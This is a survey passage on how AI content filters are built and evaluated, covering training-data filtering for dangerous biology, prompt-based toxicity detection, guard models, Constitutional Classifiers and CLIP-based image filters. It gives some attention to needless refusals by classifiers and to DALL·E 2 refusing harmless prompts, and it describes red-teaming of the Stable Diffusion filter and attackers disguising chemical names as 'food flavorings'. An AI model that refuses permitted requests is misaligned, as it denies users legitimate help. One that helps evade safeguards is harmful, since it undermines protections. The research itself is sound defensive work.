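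The filters' accuracy was not measured on the actual training data. About 375 million documents passed the word list without further review. If one in a thousand contained material the list was meant to catch, 375,000 such documents reached the model. Reading a random sample of the documents that passed would be one way to estimate the actual rate.

Another option is to skip the list and have the classifier check every document. The researchers estimate that the full two-stage system used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. About a quarter of that went to classifying the flagged documents from the main phase, which were about one in twelve of that phase's documents. Classifying every document in the phase would have taken roughly 2.6% as much computing as training if flagged documents are of average length, and less if they are longer. That might be a reasonable amount of computing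 to close the gap.

### What the filtered models knew

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Training had a long main phase and a short final phase with more scientific text, and the researchers tried the list with and without the classifier in each phase. They tested knowledge close to dangerous biology in two ways. One was a multiple-choice test that left out questions other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the rest. Guessing would score about 25% on either test. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, reasoning and reading.

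| Main phase | Final phase | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List alone | List alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List alone | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List alone | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

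All four filtered models scored close to chance when they rated answers separately. This is the best evidence that the list didn't miss too much, since whatever got through wasn't enough to teach the models the subject. But their multiple-choice scores stayed about ten points above chance, possibly because they kept some knowledge or learned tricks for choosing between options.

The list alone suppressed the target knowledge about as well as the list with a classifier, but it removed 9.36% of documents from the final phase, compared with 4.96% for the two stages together. The model trained on data filtered by the list alone throughout had the lowest general score, but it scored only half a point below the model trained on unfiltered data, a difference that could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

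Filtering with a list of biological terms is most likely to damage a model's knowledge of harmless biology, and that effect is harder to assess. The researchers included school and college biology in their tests of general ability and described the overall effect of filtering as minor. Their stronger claim, that they saw no net loss, covers only subjects outside biology. The general averages can't show whether harmless biology suffered, because only four of the 57 subjects in the general knowledge test are in or close to biology, and even a sharp fall in those four would hardly change the average.

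The filters removed some harmless text. Among the documents deleted by the list and classifier together were a summary of research on Crohn's disease, a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19. The researchers had told Llama to leave out words that the pandemic made common, such as "coronavirus", but "coronaviruses" still got onto the list. They had also set the classifier's threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they preferred deleting too much to missing something. Even a classifier that reads context does little to protect harmless documents when its threshold is that low. At a threshold of 0.5, the two stages would have removed 0.94% of documents from the main phase, compared with the 8.42% that the list removed alone.

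Even after the team trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens from the papers it had tried to exclude, they were still harder to teach the subject than models protected only after training. But a filtered model could answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so filtering the training data doesn't stop a model from using the same text when a user or a search tool supplies it.

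### Why toxic language is a different problem

These results don't transfer to lists of offensive words. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two smaller models from another team, one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the other to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with a prompt containing examples of compliance.

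Their explanation is that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in what the model knows. Being rude or complying with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn to do either from a few examples. Other researchers have suggested that a model may need to be trained on harmful text to learn not to produce it. The evidence comes from small models, with 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. If the explanation is right, a developer who deletes every page containing a slur also deletes the examples that could teach a model to tell whether the word is being used as an insult, in a quotation or as a greeting between friends.

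## How a written description becomes a filter, from 2021

The word list used to remove pages from C4 includes ordinary phrases such as "tied up" and "make me some". *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) used these examples to argue that banning words works badly. A ban keeps a model from learning about harmless subjects, and the model can still write racist or threatening text with words that nobody would ban. They proposed describing the harm in plain language and having a language model judge whether a text fits the description.

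A description can become a filter in four ways. A model can answer a question about it, test whether a text implies it, read it as part of a written policy, or use it to write training examples for another model. One of Schick and colleagues' examples, "I'm going to hunt you down!", is useful for comparing the first three methods because it contains no slur, swear word or group name. A word list could catch it only by including a word such as "hunt".

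### Asking a yes-or-no question

A language model estimates how likely each word is to come next in a text. Schick and colleagues' method, self-diagnosis, turns these estimates into a score:

1. Put the text in quotation marks.
2. Add the question "Does the above text contain a threat?" and the word "Answer:".
3. Read off the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as the next word.
4. Calculate p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

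If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 6%, "No" 2% and all other words 92%, the score is 0.75. The filter flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. Replacing "a threat" with another descriptor creates a new filter without any training. The researchers tried six, mostly adapted from Perspective's definitions:

| Harm | Descriptor |
|---|---|
| Identity attack | "negative or hateful language targeting someone because of their identity" |
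| Threat | "a threat" |
| Toxicity | "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language" |
| Profanity | "swear words, curse words, or other obscene or profane language" |
| Sexually explicit | "sexually explicit language" |
| Severe toxicity | "very hateful, aggressive, disrespectful language" |

The researchers tested the method on sentences written by GPT-2. For each harm, they took the 10,000 sentences that Perspective rated most likely to contain it and the 10,000 it rated least likely, and used Perspective's scores as the correct answers. On average, the largest GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters) was right 72.7% of the time, and the largest T5 model (11 billion) was right 87.3% of the time. The smallest GPT-2 model did no better than chance.

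These figures measure agreement with Perspective, so sharing Perspective's biases would have raised a model's score. The test was also fairly easy, because it left out the middle of Perspective's ranking. Although the models had no training examples, the researchers used 2,000 examples to choose the threshold.

Small changes to the prompt could greatly affect how well the models did. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" made nearly every model much worse, although neither word has anything to do with harm. When the prompt used the term "toxic language" without defining it, the smaller models fell to chance level, while the larger ones still did reasonably well.

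*Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference* (Wang and Chang, 2022) compared self-diagnosis with a word list on posts that people had labelled. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive posts. Guessing would score about 0.50.

| Posts | Word list | GPT-2 with a question |
|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HateXplain | 0.49 | 0.50 |
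| Tweets from a 2019 competition | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The competition's organisers had collected their tweets by keyword, which probably explains the list's success there. GPT-2's scores are the best Wang and Chang found after trying different questions. On the first dataset, a question about "intentional offensiveness or toxicity" scored 0.55, but one that listed six adjectives, including "rude" and "hateful", scored 0.35. In some of the errors they examined, the model reacted to a harmless word or hashtag, and in others to a swear word in an inoffensive post. GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, but its results show that a filter can use a description and still rely on matching surface cues.

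### Testing what a text implies

Some language models are trained to classify whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference. To make a filter, an operator supplies a post as the premise and a claim about it as the hypothesis. Goldzycher and Schneider (2022), in *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection*, used the claim "That contains hate speech." Their model, a version of BART, was trained on general inference examples but not on detecting hate speech.

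The model gives probabilities for entailment, contradiction and "neutral". Goldzycher and Schneider ignored "neutral" and flagged a post if

p(entailment) / (p(entailment) + p(contradiction)) ≥ 0.5

Suppose the model rates a post 80% neutral (neither implying nor contradicting the claim), 12% entailment and 8% contradiction. The score is 0.6, so the filter flags the post even though the most likely label was neutral.

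The filter would probably flag "I'm going to hunt you down!" as hate speech. That would be a mistake under HateCheck's definition, because nothing in the sentence connects the threat to a protected group. The filter flagged 92% of the HateCheck sentences that abuse individuals for reasons other than group membership.

Its overall accuracy on HateCheck was 79.4%, compared with 76.6% for Perspective. But a filter that flagged everything would score 68.8%, the share of HateCheck's cases that are hateful. Two other wordings of the claim, one of them "That is hateful.", scored only 66.6%.

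The filter handled group names much better than some trained classifiers had. It was right about 96.0% of neutral mentions and 97.4% of positive ones, whereas the BERT classifier trained on the Davidson tweets got only about a fifth of either right. The filter uses BART, not BERT, so the training data may not explain the whole improvement. But the filter also flagged every sentence that denounced hate, and it was right about only a third of reclaimed slurs and of negated hate. Avoiding keyword-sampled training data may therefore keep a classifier from flagging group names, but not from flagging hateful words used in sentences that denounce or negate hate.

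### Adding more hypotheses

Goldzycher and Schneider tried to correct these errors with four rules, each of which uses extra hypotheses:

- Target: the model tests "This text is about women" and similar claims for six other groups. If none holds, the filter clears the post. This rule should clear "I'm going to hunt you down!"
- Counterspeech: software finds any text in quotation marks and replaces it with "[X]". The filter flags the post only if the quoted text is hateful and the rest implies "This text supports [X]."
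- Reclaimed slurs: if the post implies "This text is about myself", the filter clears it.
- Dehumanising comparisons: if the post mentions a protected group, has a negative sentiment and is about insects, apes, primates, rats or a plague, the filter flags it.

They developed the rules by studying errors on HateCheck, so ETHOS, a set of 997 YouTube and Reddit comments, is a fairer test. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

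| Rule added | HateCheck | ETHOS |
|---|---|---|
| Target | +3.3 | +9.1 |
| Counterspeech | +4.6 | 0.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| Dehumanising comparisons | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| All four | +7.9 | +10.0 |

The paper's conclusion gives the combined gains as 7.9% and 10.0%, but they are percentage points. Accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3% on HateCheck and from 69.6% to 79.6% on ETHOS, where it roughly matched BERT classifiers trained on that dataset. The loss from the fourth rule on ETHOS is about one comment.

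The counterspeech rule raised accuracy on HateCheck's quoted examples from 0% to 100%. On sentences that referred to hate without quotation marks, all four rules together reached only 8.5% accuracy. The rule also creates a loophole, because a post can quote someone and add hateful remarks outside the quotation marks. When the researchers had the model check the outside text too, the whole gain disappeared. They thought the model was misreading angry denunciations of hate as hate speech.

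The rules also made the filter miss more abuse. It caught 72.9% of hateful sentences with slurs, down from 85.4%, and 76.4% of implicit insults, down from 89.3%. The rule for reclaimed slurs accounts for much of the drop on implicit insults, probably because some of them are worded as statements about the writer.

The target rule also depends on a hand-written list. Goldzycher and Schneider warn that the filter would miss hate speech against groups not on the list. Listing characteristics such as religion and disability instead of particular groups raised the rule's gain on ETHOS from 5.9 to 9.1 points, so a more general description can cover some of what a list of groups leaves out.

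Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, tested the first three rules in Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. The rules helped when the researchers knew what kind of posts to expect but had no English training data of that kind. When they had such data, training on it first was hard to outperform.

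### Guard models that read definitions

Guard models take longer descriptions, and most have had training in applying them. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, trained the language model Llama 2 on prompts and answers that Meta's staff had labelled using six categories. For each decision, the guard model receives:

- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's
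- numbered categories, each with a definition
- the conversation
- the required output format

The category "Violence & Hate" covers statements that encourage violence or could help people plan it. It also covers statements that "advocate discrimination, contain slurs, or voice hateful sentiments against people" because of characteristics such as race or disability. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds a line with the category's code. An operator can set a threshold on the probability of that first word, which serves as the score.

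This definition doesn't make clear what the model should do with "I'm going to hunt you down!" The sentence threatens violence, but it doesn't obviously encourage others to commit it or help them plan it. The answer probably depends on how Meta's staff labelled threats in the training data. The phrase "contain slurs" is also a problem because it describes words rather than their use, so read literally, it could cover a reclaimed slur.

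Google's guard model, which *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes, checks one harm at a time. For hate speech, its instruction forbids content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" based on any of eight characteristics, then asks whether the user's message violates this principle. The answer must begin with "Yes" or "No", and the score is

(p(Yes)^(1/*T*) + *α*) / (p(Yes)^(1/*T*) + p(No)^(1/*T*) + 2*α*)

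Raising *T* makes scores less extreme, and raising *α* pulls them towards 0.5. Google's team used *T* = 1 and *α* = 0 in its main tests, which makes the formula the same as the one for self-diagnosis. The threat should score low under the hate principle and high under harassment, which Google defines to include physical threats.

The published hate speech instruction leaves out age, veteran status and gender identity, which Google's full guidelines protect. It also leaves out the guidelines' explicit exception for positive references to protected groups. That exception could still have influenced the model through human labels, but an operator can't find it in the text the model receives.

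In October 2025, OpenAI released a guard model that takes a whole policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts it with ordinary classifiers, which learn from labelled examples and never receive the policy that the labellers followed. A template in LM Studio's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* has sections for definitions of key terms, content that violates the policy (label 1) and content that doesn't (label 0). A gaming forum could write a policy that bans "I'm going to hunt you down!" in private messages but allows it as banter during a match, though the model would need to know where the player wrote it.

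The filter usually returns a verdict without a numerical score, so an operator who wants it to be stricter has to rewrite the policy. A written policy is easier for people to inspect than a threshold, but harder to adjust in small steps.

The model's written reasoning may help an operator find a badly worded rule. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can include made-up content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy. The reasoning is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached its verdict.

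In OpenAI's internal test, a text counted as a success only if the model classified it correctly under every one of several policies. The larger version succeeded on 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from. Accuracy on a single policy can be much higher than these scores. OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies, but if there were five and errors were independent, an accuracy of about 86% on each would produce the 46.3% score.

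OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the model. Reasoning about every post takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI often uses small classifiers to select the content that a similar reasoning model then reviews. As with the two-stage filter for dangerous biology, the reasoning model can't catch anything the classifiers miss.

### Which guard models accept new rules

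An operator can type a new definition into any model that takes text, but the model may not apply it. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to use the categories it received. In some training examples, they removed the category a text violated and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so the model couldn't memorise them.

They then tested Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which uses different categories. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1.

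| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own categories | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | 0.847 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories and a few examples of each | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's own classifier | 0.856 |

Changing Llama Guard's categories added only 0.010. The old and new categories overlap, so we can't tell from this gain how closely the model followed the new ones. The largest gain came from adding examples, which suggests that labelled examples remain useful even when a model has a written definition. ShieldGemma can also take new definitions, and Google's team used OpenAI's when testing it on the same benchmark.

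Some models that take written labels are less flexible. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model of the same name that receives the names and descriptions of its tasks and labels along with the text. Operators can choose which tasks to run, including detecting 14 kinds of harm, but the developers claim flexibility only for combinations of tasks and labels that the model already supports. The model flags a kind of harm when its estimated probability is at least 0.5.

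*SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, argues that guard models trained on fixed rules learn shortcuts that link surface features of the content to a label, so adding a new rule to the prompt may not change the verdict. The team trained its own model on the same content under different policies. For example, a text labeled unsafe was relabeled safe when they added an exemption that covered it. On a test with changing rules, the model was 74% accurate, compared with 65% for a general Qwen model. Independent tests of whether guard models follow their policies also give mixed results.

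| Guard model | What it receives | Output | New rules without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Category definitions | "Safe" or "unsafe", with category codes | Yes, with a small gain in one test |
| ShieldGemma | One principle at a time | "Yes" or "No", converted to a score | Yes, though trained on six harms |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | A whole policy | Reasoning and a verdict | Yes, by design |
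| GLiGuard | Task and label descriptions | A probability for each label | Only combinations of supported tasks and labels |
| SingGuard | A set of active rules | "Safe" or "unsafe", with the rule broken | Yes, by design |

### Using rules to write training examples

The fourth method uses a description to produce the examples from which a classifier learns. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, developed it at Anthropic to stop people from using its Claude models to make weapons of mass destruction. They worked in four steps:

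1. They wrote a "constitution" that lists harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry.
2. A language model without training to refuse harmful requests wrote prompts for these categories, then harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding common tricks for evading safeguards.
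4. The researchers trained one classifier for prompts and another for answers, adding ordinary harmless text to reduce false positives.

The classifiers learn the rules mainly from these examples, so changing a rule requires generating new examples and retraining. But unlike researchers who search for rare harmful posts, a developer can generate as many examples of each category as needed, including harmless ones. Of the about 1.26 million training examples for *HaloGuard 1.0*, 35.0% are harmful prompts and 47.9% are harmless prompts that come close to breaking a rule. Jigsaw had to search for harmless text containing "gay" after the bias appeared, but a developer using this method can include such text from the start if someone thinks to ask for it.

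Anthropic's answer classifier updates its score as Claude writes and stops the answer as soon as the score exceeds a threshold. A long harmless answer therefore has more chances to trigger a false positive than a short one.

For their improved version, Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives within set limits. For example, the false-positive rate on multi-turn conversations from a public dataset could rise by at most half a percentage point. The table shows how the published refusal figures have changed.

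| System | Refusals on Claude traffic |
|---|---|
| Prototype | About 44% of traffic |
| Improved version | About 1.74% of traffic |
| Version for chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| System published in January 2026 | 0.05% of queries |

Between the prototype and the improved version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of harmless categories, reset the thresholds and made the training examples more varied. They considered written descriptions of permitted content essential for avoiding needless refusals. But because they made these changes together, the drop from 44% doesn't measure how much the descriptions contributed.

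The 0.38-point increase, measured in a sample of 5,000 conversations, represents about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it was not statistically significant. But Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false positives for people who asked harmless questions about chemistry.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the latest figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries during one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and calls it an 87% drop. The paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), defines the figure as the share of all production queries refused, which would include any harmful ones. The 87% is also approximate, because it compares this share with the earlier increase of 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic measured on a different model.

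Even at a refusal rate as low as 0.05%, or 500 refusals per million queries, most refusals could be mistakes. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, only 100 of those 500 refused queries would be harmful, and the other 400 would be harmless.

The low rate owes much to the system's design. A first classifier that takes little compute checks every exchange using Claude's internal calculations. When it flags one, a stronger classifier reviews it, so a false alarm at the first stage need not cause a refusal. Anthropic also began judging answers together with the prompts that produced them. In earlier tests, attackers had told Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", and the resulting answers looked harmless on their own. These coded terms resemble the company names that 4chan users substituted for slurs, but a classifier that has the prompt also has the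 instructions that define the terms.

These refusal figures all concern weapons. They show that a filter built from written rules can flag very little ordinary traffic, but they aren't evidence of how such filters treat identity terms or African American English.

### What a description can state and what the model adds

Suppose someone posts, "He wrote 'I'm going to hunt you down!', so I called the police." The post quotes the threat word for word, so a model that took the question "Does the above text contain a threat?" literally would answer yes. A longer description, unlike a word list, can specify that the filter should ignore threats that the writer is only reporting.

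Descriptions can also refer to the speaker and the target. Llama Guard's rule on self-harm treats users and chatbots differently. If a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, even a supportive reply from the chatbot counts as unsafe unless it links to health resources. HateCheck's definition of hate speech depends on the target. Exceptions can cover whole subjects, such as the medical and scientific terms for anatomy that Google's guidelines permit.

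A filter can apply such a rule only if it has the necessary information. A policy might allow a slur when the speaker belongs to the group it once targeted, but a short post often doesn't reveal who wrote it. Goldzycher and Schneider used the hypothesis "This text is about myself" as a substitute for that information, but it got only about two-thirds of HateCheck's reclaimed slurs right.

The model's earlier training also affects how it applies a description, because the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" depend on the text it learned from. Wang and Chang suspected that GPT-2 understood offensiveness poorly partly because developers remove offensive text from training data. Guard models then learn from labels, so they can still pick up annotators' misreadings of AAE, however carefully someone has worded the policy. When a language model writes the training examples, its stereotypes about how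 harmful people talk may enter the data.

Google's team tried to remove one such association by replacing identity terms in ShieldGemma's training examples. If a sentence mentioned a Japanese person, a language model wrote a version with another ethnicity, and the team gave the new version the original's label. This makes it harder for the guard model to treat one group's name as a sign of harm. The replacements covered gender, race, ethnicity, sexual orientation and religion, but not dialect, and changing one identity term can't turn a sentence into African American English.

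## Image filters built from short lists of concepts, 2021 to 2026

A written description can also filter images if software can measure how well the words match a picture. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, made this easy. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes training it on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. An operator can type "a violent scene", and CLIP will score any image against the phrase without labelled examples of violence.

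### How a phrase and a threshold become a filter

One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and another part turns a text into a list of the same length. Training adjusted both parts using batches of 32,768 image-text pairs, making each image's numbers more similar to those of its own text and less similar to those of the other 32,767 texts in the batch. As a result, a photo of a dog and the phrase "a dog" produce similar lists of numbers.

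The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For an image *u* and a phrase *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

Here |*u*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of *u*'s numbers. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The filter blocks an image if its similarity to a listed phrase exceeds a threshold.

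Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose an image is (1, 2, 2), with length 3, and the word "nude" is (6, 2, −3), with length 7. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 6 + 4 − 6 = 4, so the similarity is 4 / (3 × 7), or about 0.190. A filter with a threshold of 0.19 would block the image, but raising the threshold to 0.20 would let it through. The score is not a probability, so 0.190 doesn't mean a 19% chance of nudity.

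CLIP can also choose between labels by comparing the image with each one and picking the closest, so it can pick a label only because the others fit badly.

### What one extra label changed

Radford and colleagues tested this second use on 10,000 photos of faces. They gave CLIP 14 labels that combined a race with a gender, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three crime-related labels ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP assigned a non-human label to 4.9% of the photos. *Evaluating CLIP*, a companion paper by Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), breaks the errors down by race. Photos of Black people received a non-human label 14.4% of the time, compared with 7.6% or less for every other group. Crime-related labels were most common for photos of white and Indian people, at about 25% and 24%.

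People under 20 were especially likely to receive one of these seven labels. None of the 21 labels referred to age, so the team added "child" and ran the test again.

| Age | Crime-related or non-human label, original list | Same, with "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
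| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

The model and the photos stayed the same, so the new label alone caused the change. The original labels for people probably fitted children's faces poorly, so "animal" or "thief" scored higher. Adding "child" gave these photos a better match but didn't change any photo's similarity to "thief", which is why results for adults barely improved.

This repair works only when the classifier compares labels with each other. If each phrase has its own threshold, an image close enough to "thief" is flagged no matter how well it also matches "child".

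Agarwal and colleagues also varied the threshold, using photos of members of the US Congress. When they accepted only labels with a probability of at least 4%, the leading labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A low threshold brings in weak associations that the model learned from the web.

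### The list inside Stable Diffusion

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022. Its filter used CLIP to check each finished image and replaced blocked ones with a black square. The developers published the filter's code but supplied its concepts only as lists of numbers, without the phrases they encoded. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, recovered most of the phrases by running word lists, including Shutterstock's, through CLIP and looking for matching numbers.

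The filter had 17 blocked concepts, all about nudity or sex. Each had its own threshold, such as 0.18 for "sexual", 0.19 for "nude" and 0.21 for "sex". Three more "special care" concepts described children, such as "young child". Matching one of these did not by itself block an image, but it lowered the thresholds of all 17 blocked concepts by 0.01. (The paper's pseudocode reverses this adjustment, but its text is clear.) With a threshold of 0.20, the image in the example above would normally pass. If it also matched "young child", the threshold would fall to 0.19 and the filter would block it.

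The Stable Diffusion filter's list had no concepts for violence, hate or self-harm. Rando and colleagues found that the filter did not stop violent images, even when they showed children, because the special care concepts for children only made the checks for nudity stricter. The developers said they hid the listed phrases to spare users the explicit words, but this made the gap harder to notice. Companies building on Stable Diffusion had no documentation telling them that they needed another filter for violence.

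Later tests give some idea of the gap's size. In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), people searched for prompts that produce harmful images, and the filter flagged only 40% of the images that people had marked unsafe. It probably did better in ordinary use, where people weren't looking for failures. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) sorted unsafe images into 11 categories and found that the filter covered only one, sexual content. In that category, its F1 score was 0.83 on real-world images but 0.73 on AI-generated ones, the kind it was built to check.

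### Harmless images that the list blocked

Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". Nobody had put Trump on the filter's list, just as nobody had programmed Jigsaw's early classifier to treat "gay" as toxic. A filter built from a short list of phrases also depends on what the model associates with them, and CLIP placed pictures of Trump close to "nsfw" (not safe for work).

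The evidence about women is less direct. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, generated 4,614 images from ordinary captions, and the filter flagged 36. Women appeared in 35% of the photos the captions described but accounted for 51.6% of the flags. The second figure is consistent with 16 of 31 images, presumably those with a clear gender label. At a 35% share, about 11 would be expected. The numbers are small, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the filter was stricter with women or Stable Diffusion had produced more sexualized images of them.

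*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) provides better evidence that filters can be at fault. Three widely used classifiers wrongly flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men, even when the pictures showed everyday activities.

Prompt filters can also introduce errors. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) reports that OpenAI's DALL·E 2 refused some requests for a portrait of a smiling person stroking a dog when the prompt included "trans", "transgender" or "cisgender". It also reports that Stable Diffusion produced pornographic images despite its filter.

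### From lists to definitions

Newer image filters have replaced fixed lists with models that take both an image and written instructions, the visual counterpart of guard models for text. Qu and colleagues tested an early example, GPT-4V, on about 10,000 images. They gave it OpenAI's definitions of the 11 categories, so violence and self-harm were now included. Its F1 score was 0.71 across all categories and 0.85 for sexual content, where Stable Diffusion's filter scored 0.79.

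GPT-4V's score depended on the wording of the instructions. It scored 0.61 when the researchers asked only whether an image was safe, 0.68 when they added the definitions, and 0.71 when they also told it to forget its own definition of unsafe. The written definitions evidently only partly displaced the standard the model already had.

Hateful images were also hard to judge, even with a definition. GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless images in that category and missed 14.4% of the hateful ones, including some neo-Nazi tattoos. The images came from searches for 158 unsafe keywords, so, as with HateCheck's look-alikes, the false positive rate on ordinary content should be lower.

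### Same image, different policy

Like guard models for text, image models may rely on learned shortcuts instead of the policy they receive. Researchers can test this by keeping the image the same and changing the policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* introduced such a test in March 2026, with five policies, along with a guard model called SafeGuard-VL. In July, Song, Xu and colleagues followed with *PolicyShiftGuard*, which used 28 policies covering seven kinds of risk.

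The benchmark has 2,000 items but only 265 images. Each item pairs an image with seven policies, one for each kind of risk, and the correct answer is "block" if any of the seven forbids the image. Almost every image should be blocked in some items and allowed in others. For example, a nude oil painting is acceptable under the social media policy, which exempts art, but not under the family policy, which has no exceptions.

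Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed nudity or was a work of art, and fixed rules turned the majority's answers into the benchmark's verdict. People who judged items without seeing these verdicts agreed with them 88% to 90% of the time. Some disagreement may come from the policies. The social media policy lists medical content as allowed, but it also forbids exposed genitals outside art, sport and cultural customs. The benchmark's rule blocks a photo of genitals from an anatomy textbook, though a careful reader of the policy could defend either verdict.

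The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of items with the same image and kind of risk but opposite correct answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both items correctly. A model that blocked everything would score 0, and one that guessed at random would score about 25. The first row below is a calculation for comparison, and the other rows are averages over two sets of policies.

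| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking everything | 66.7 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7B) | 76.9 | 72.1 |

Llama Guard 4 and SafeGuard-VL did far worse than random guessing on the paired items, which means they usually gave the same verdict regardless of the policy. SafeGuard-VL's developers had built it to follow changing policies, so designing a model for this purpose doesn't guarantee that it will follow them on someone else's test.

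Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard in two stages. They first shuffled the order and names of the policies so that the model could not rely on either. They then used 1,908 pairs in which one policy blocked an image and another allowed it, with an extra penalty for treating the two alike:

penalty = max(0, *m* − [*s*(block, strict policy) − *s*(block, lenient policy)])

Here *s* is the model's score for the verdict "block", and *m* is the gap the developers want between the two policies. If *m* is 1 and the scores are 3.0 and 2.6, the penalty is 0.6. When the team left out this penalty but kept the extra examples, F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2.

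The table overstates PolicyShiftGuard's lead because half the test used policies from its first stage of training, though with new images. On 12 policies it had not trained on, its accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 78.3% for Gemini. PolicyShiftGuard still did better on the paired items, at 70.4 against 55.9. It also took about 0.16 seconds per image, while Gemini took six. All the policies are in English and share a tidy format, so the results may not extend to the longer, messier rules platforms write.

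### Whether "unsafe" is one thing

Some safeguards act before an image exists by altering the numbers that represent the prompt. They often remove a single "unsafe" pattern that developers calculated once from a list of harmful terms. In *Keep It CALM* (October 2026), Park, Lee and Shim tested whether one pattern can represent every harm. They wrote 30 terms for each of seven harms, including hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and compared the terms' numerical representations.

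The seven harms had little in common. Effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions a set of terms varies in, was about 22 for the 30 terms of a single harm and 187 for all 210 terms together. If the harms had shared a common core, the second figure would have been much closer to the first. A pattern calculated from six of the harms also covered the seventh poorly.

Removing a broader pattern caused the opposite problem by distorting harmless prompts on related subjects. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate harmful terms from ordinary ones, and it caught 94.5% of harmful terms it had not trained on. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary harmless terms, but 27.0% of harmless terms about subjects that border on harm, such as combat sports, medical emergencies and historical conflicts. These rates are for terms in prompts, not finished images, so they can't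 be read as error rates for image filters.

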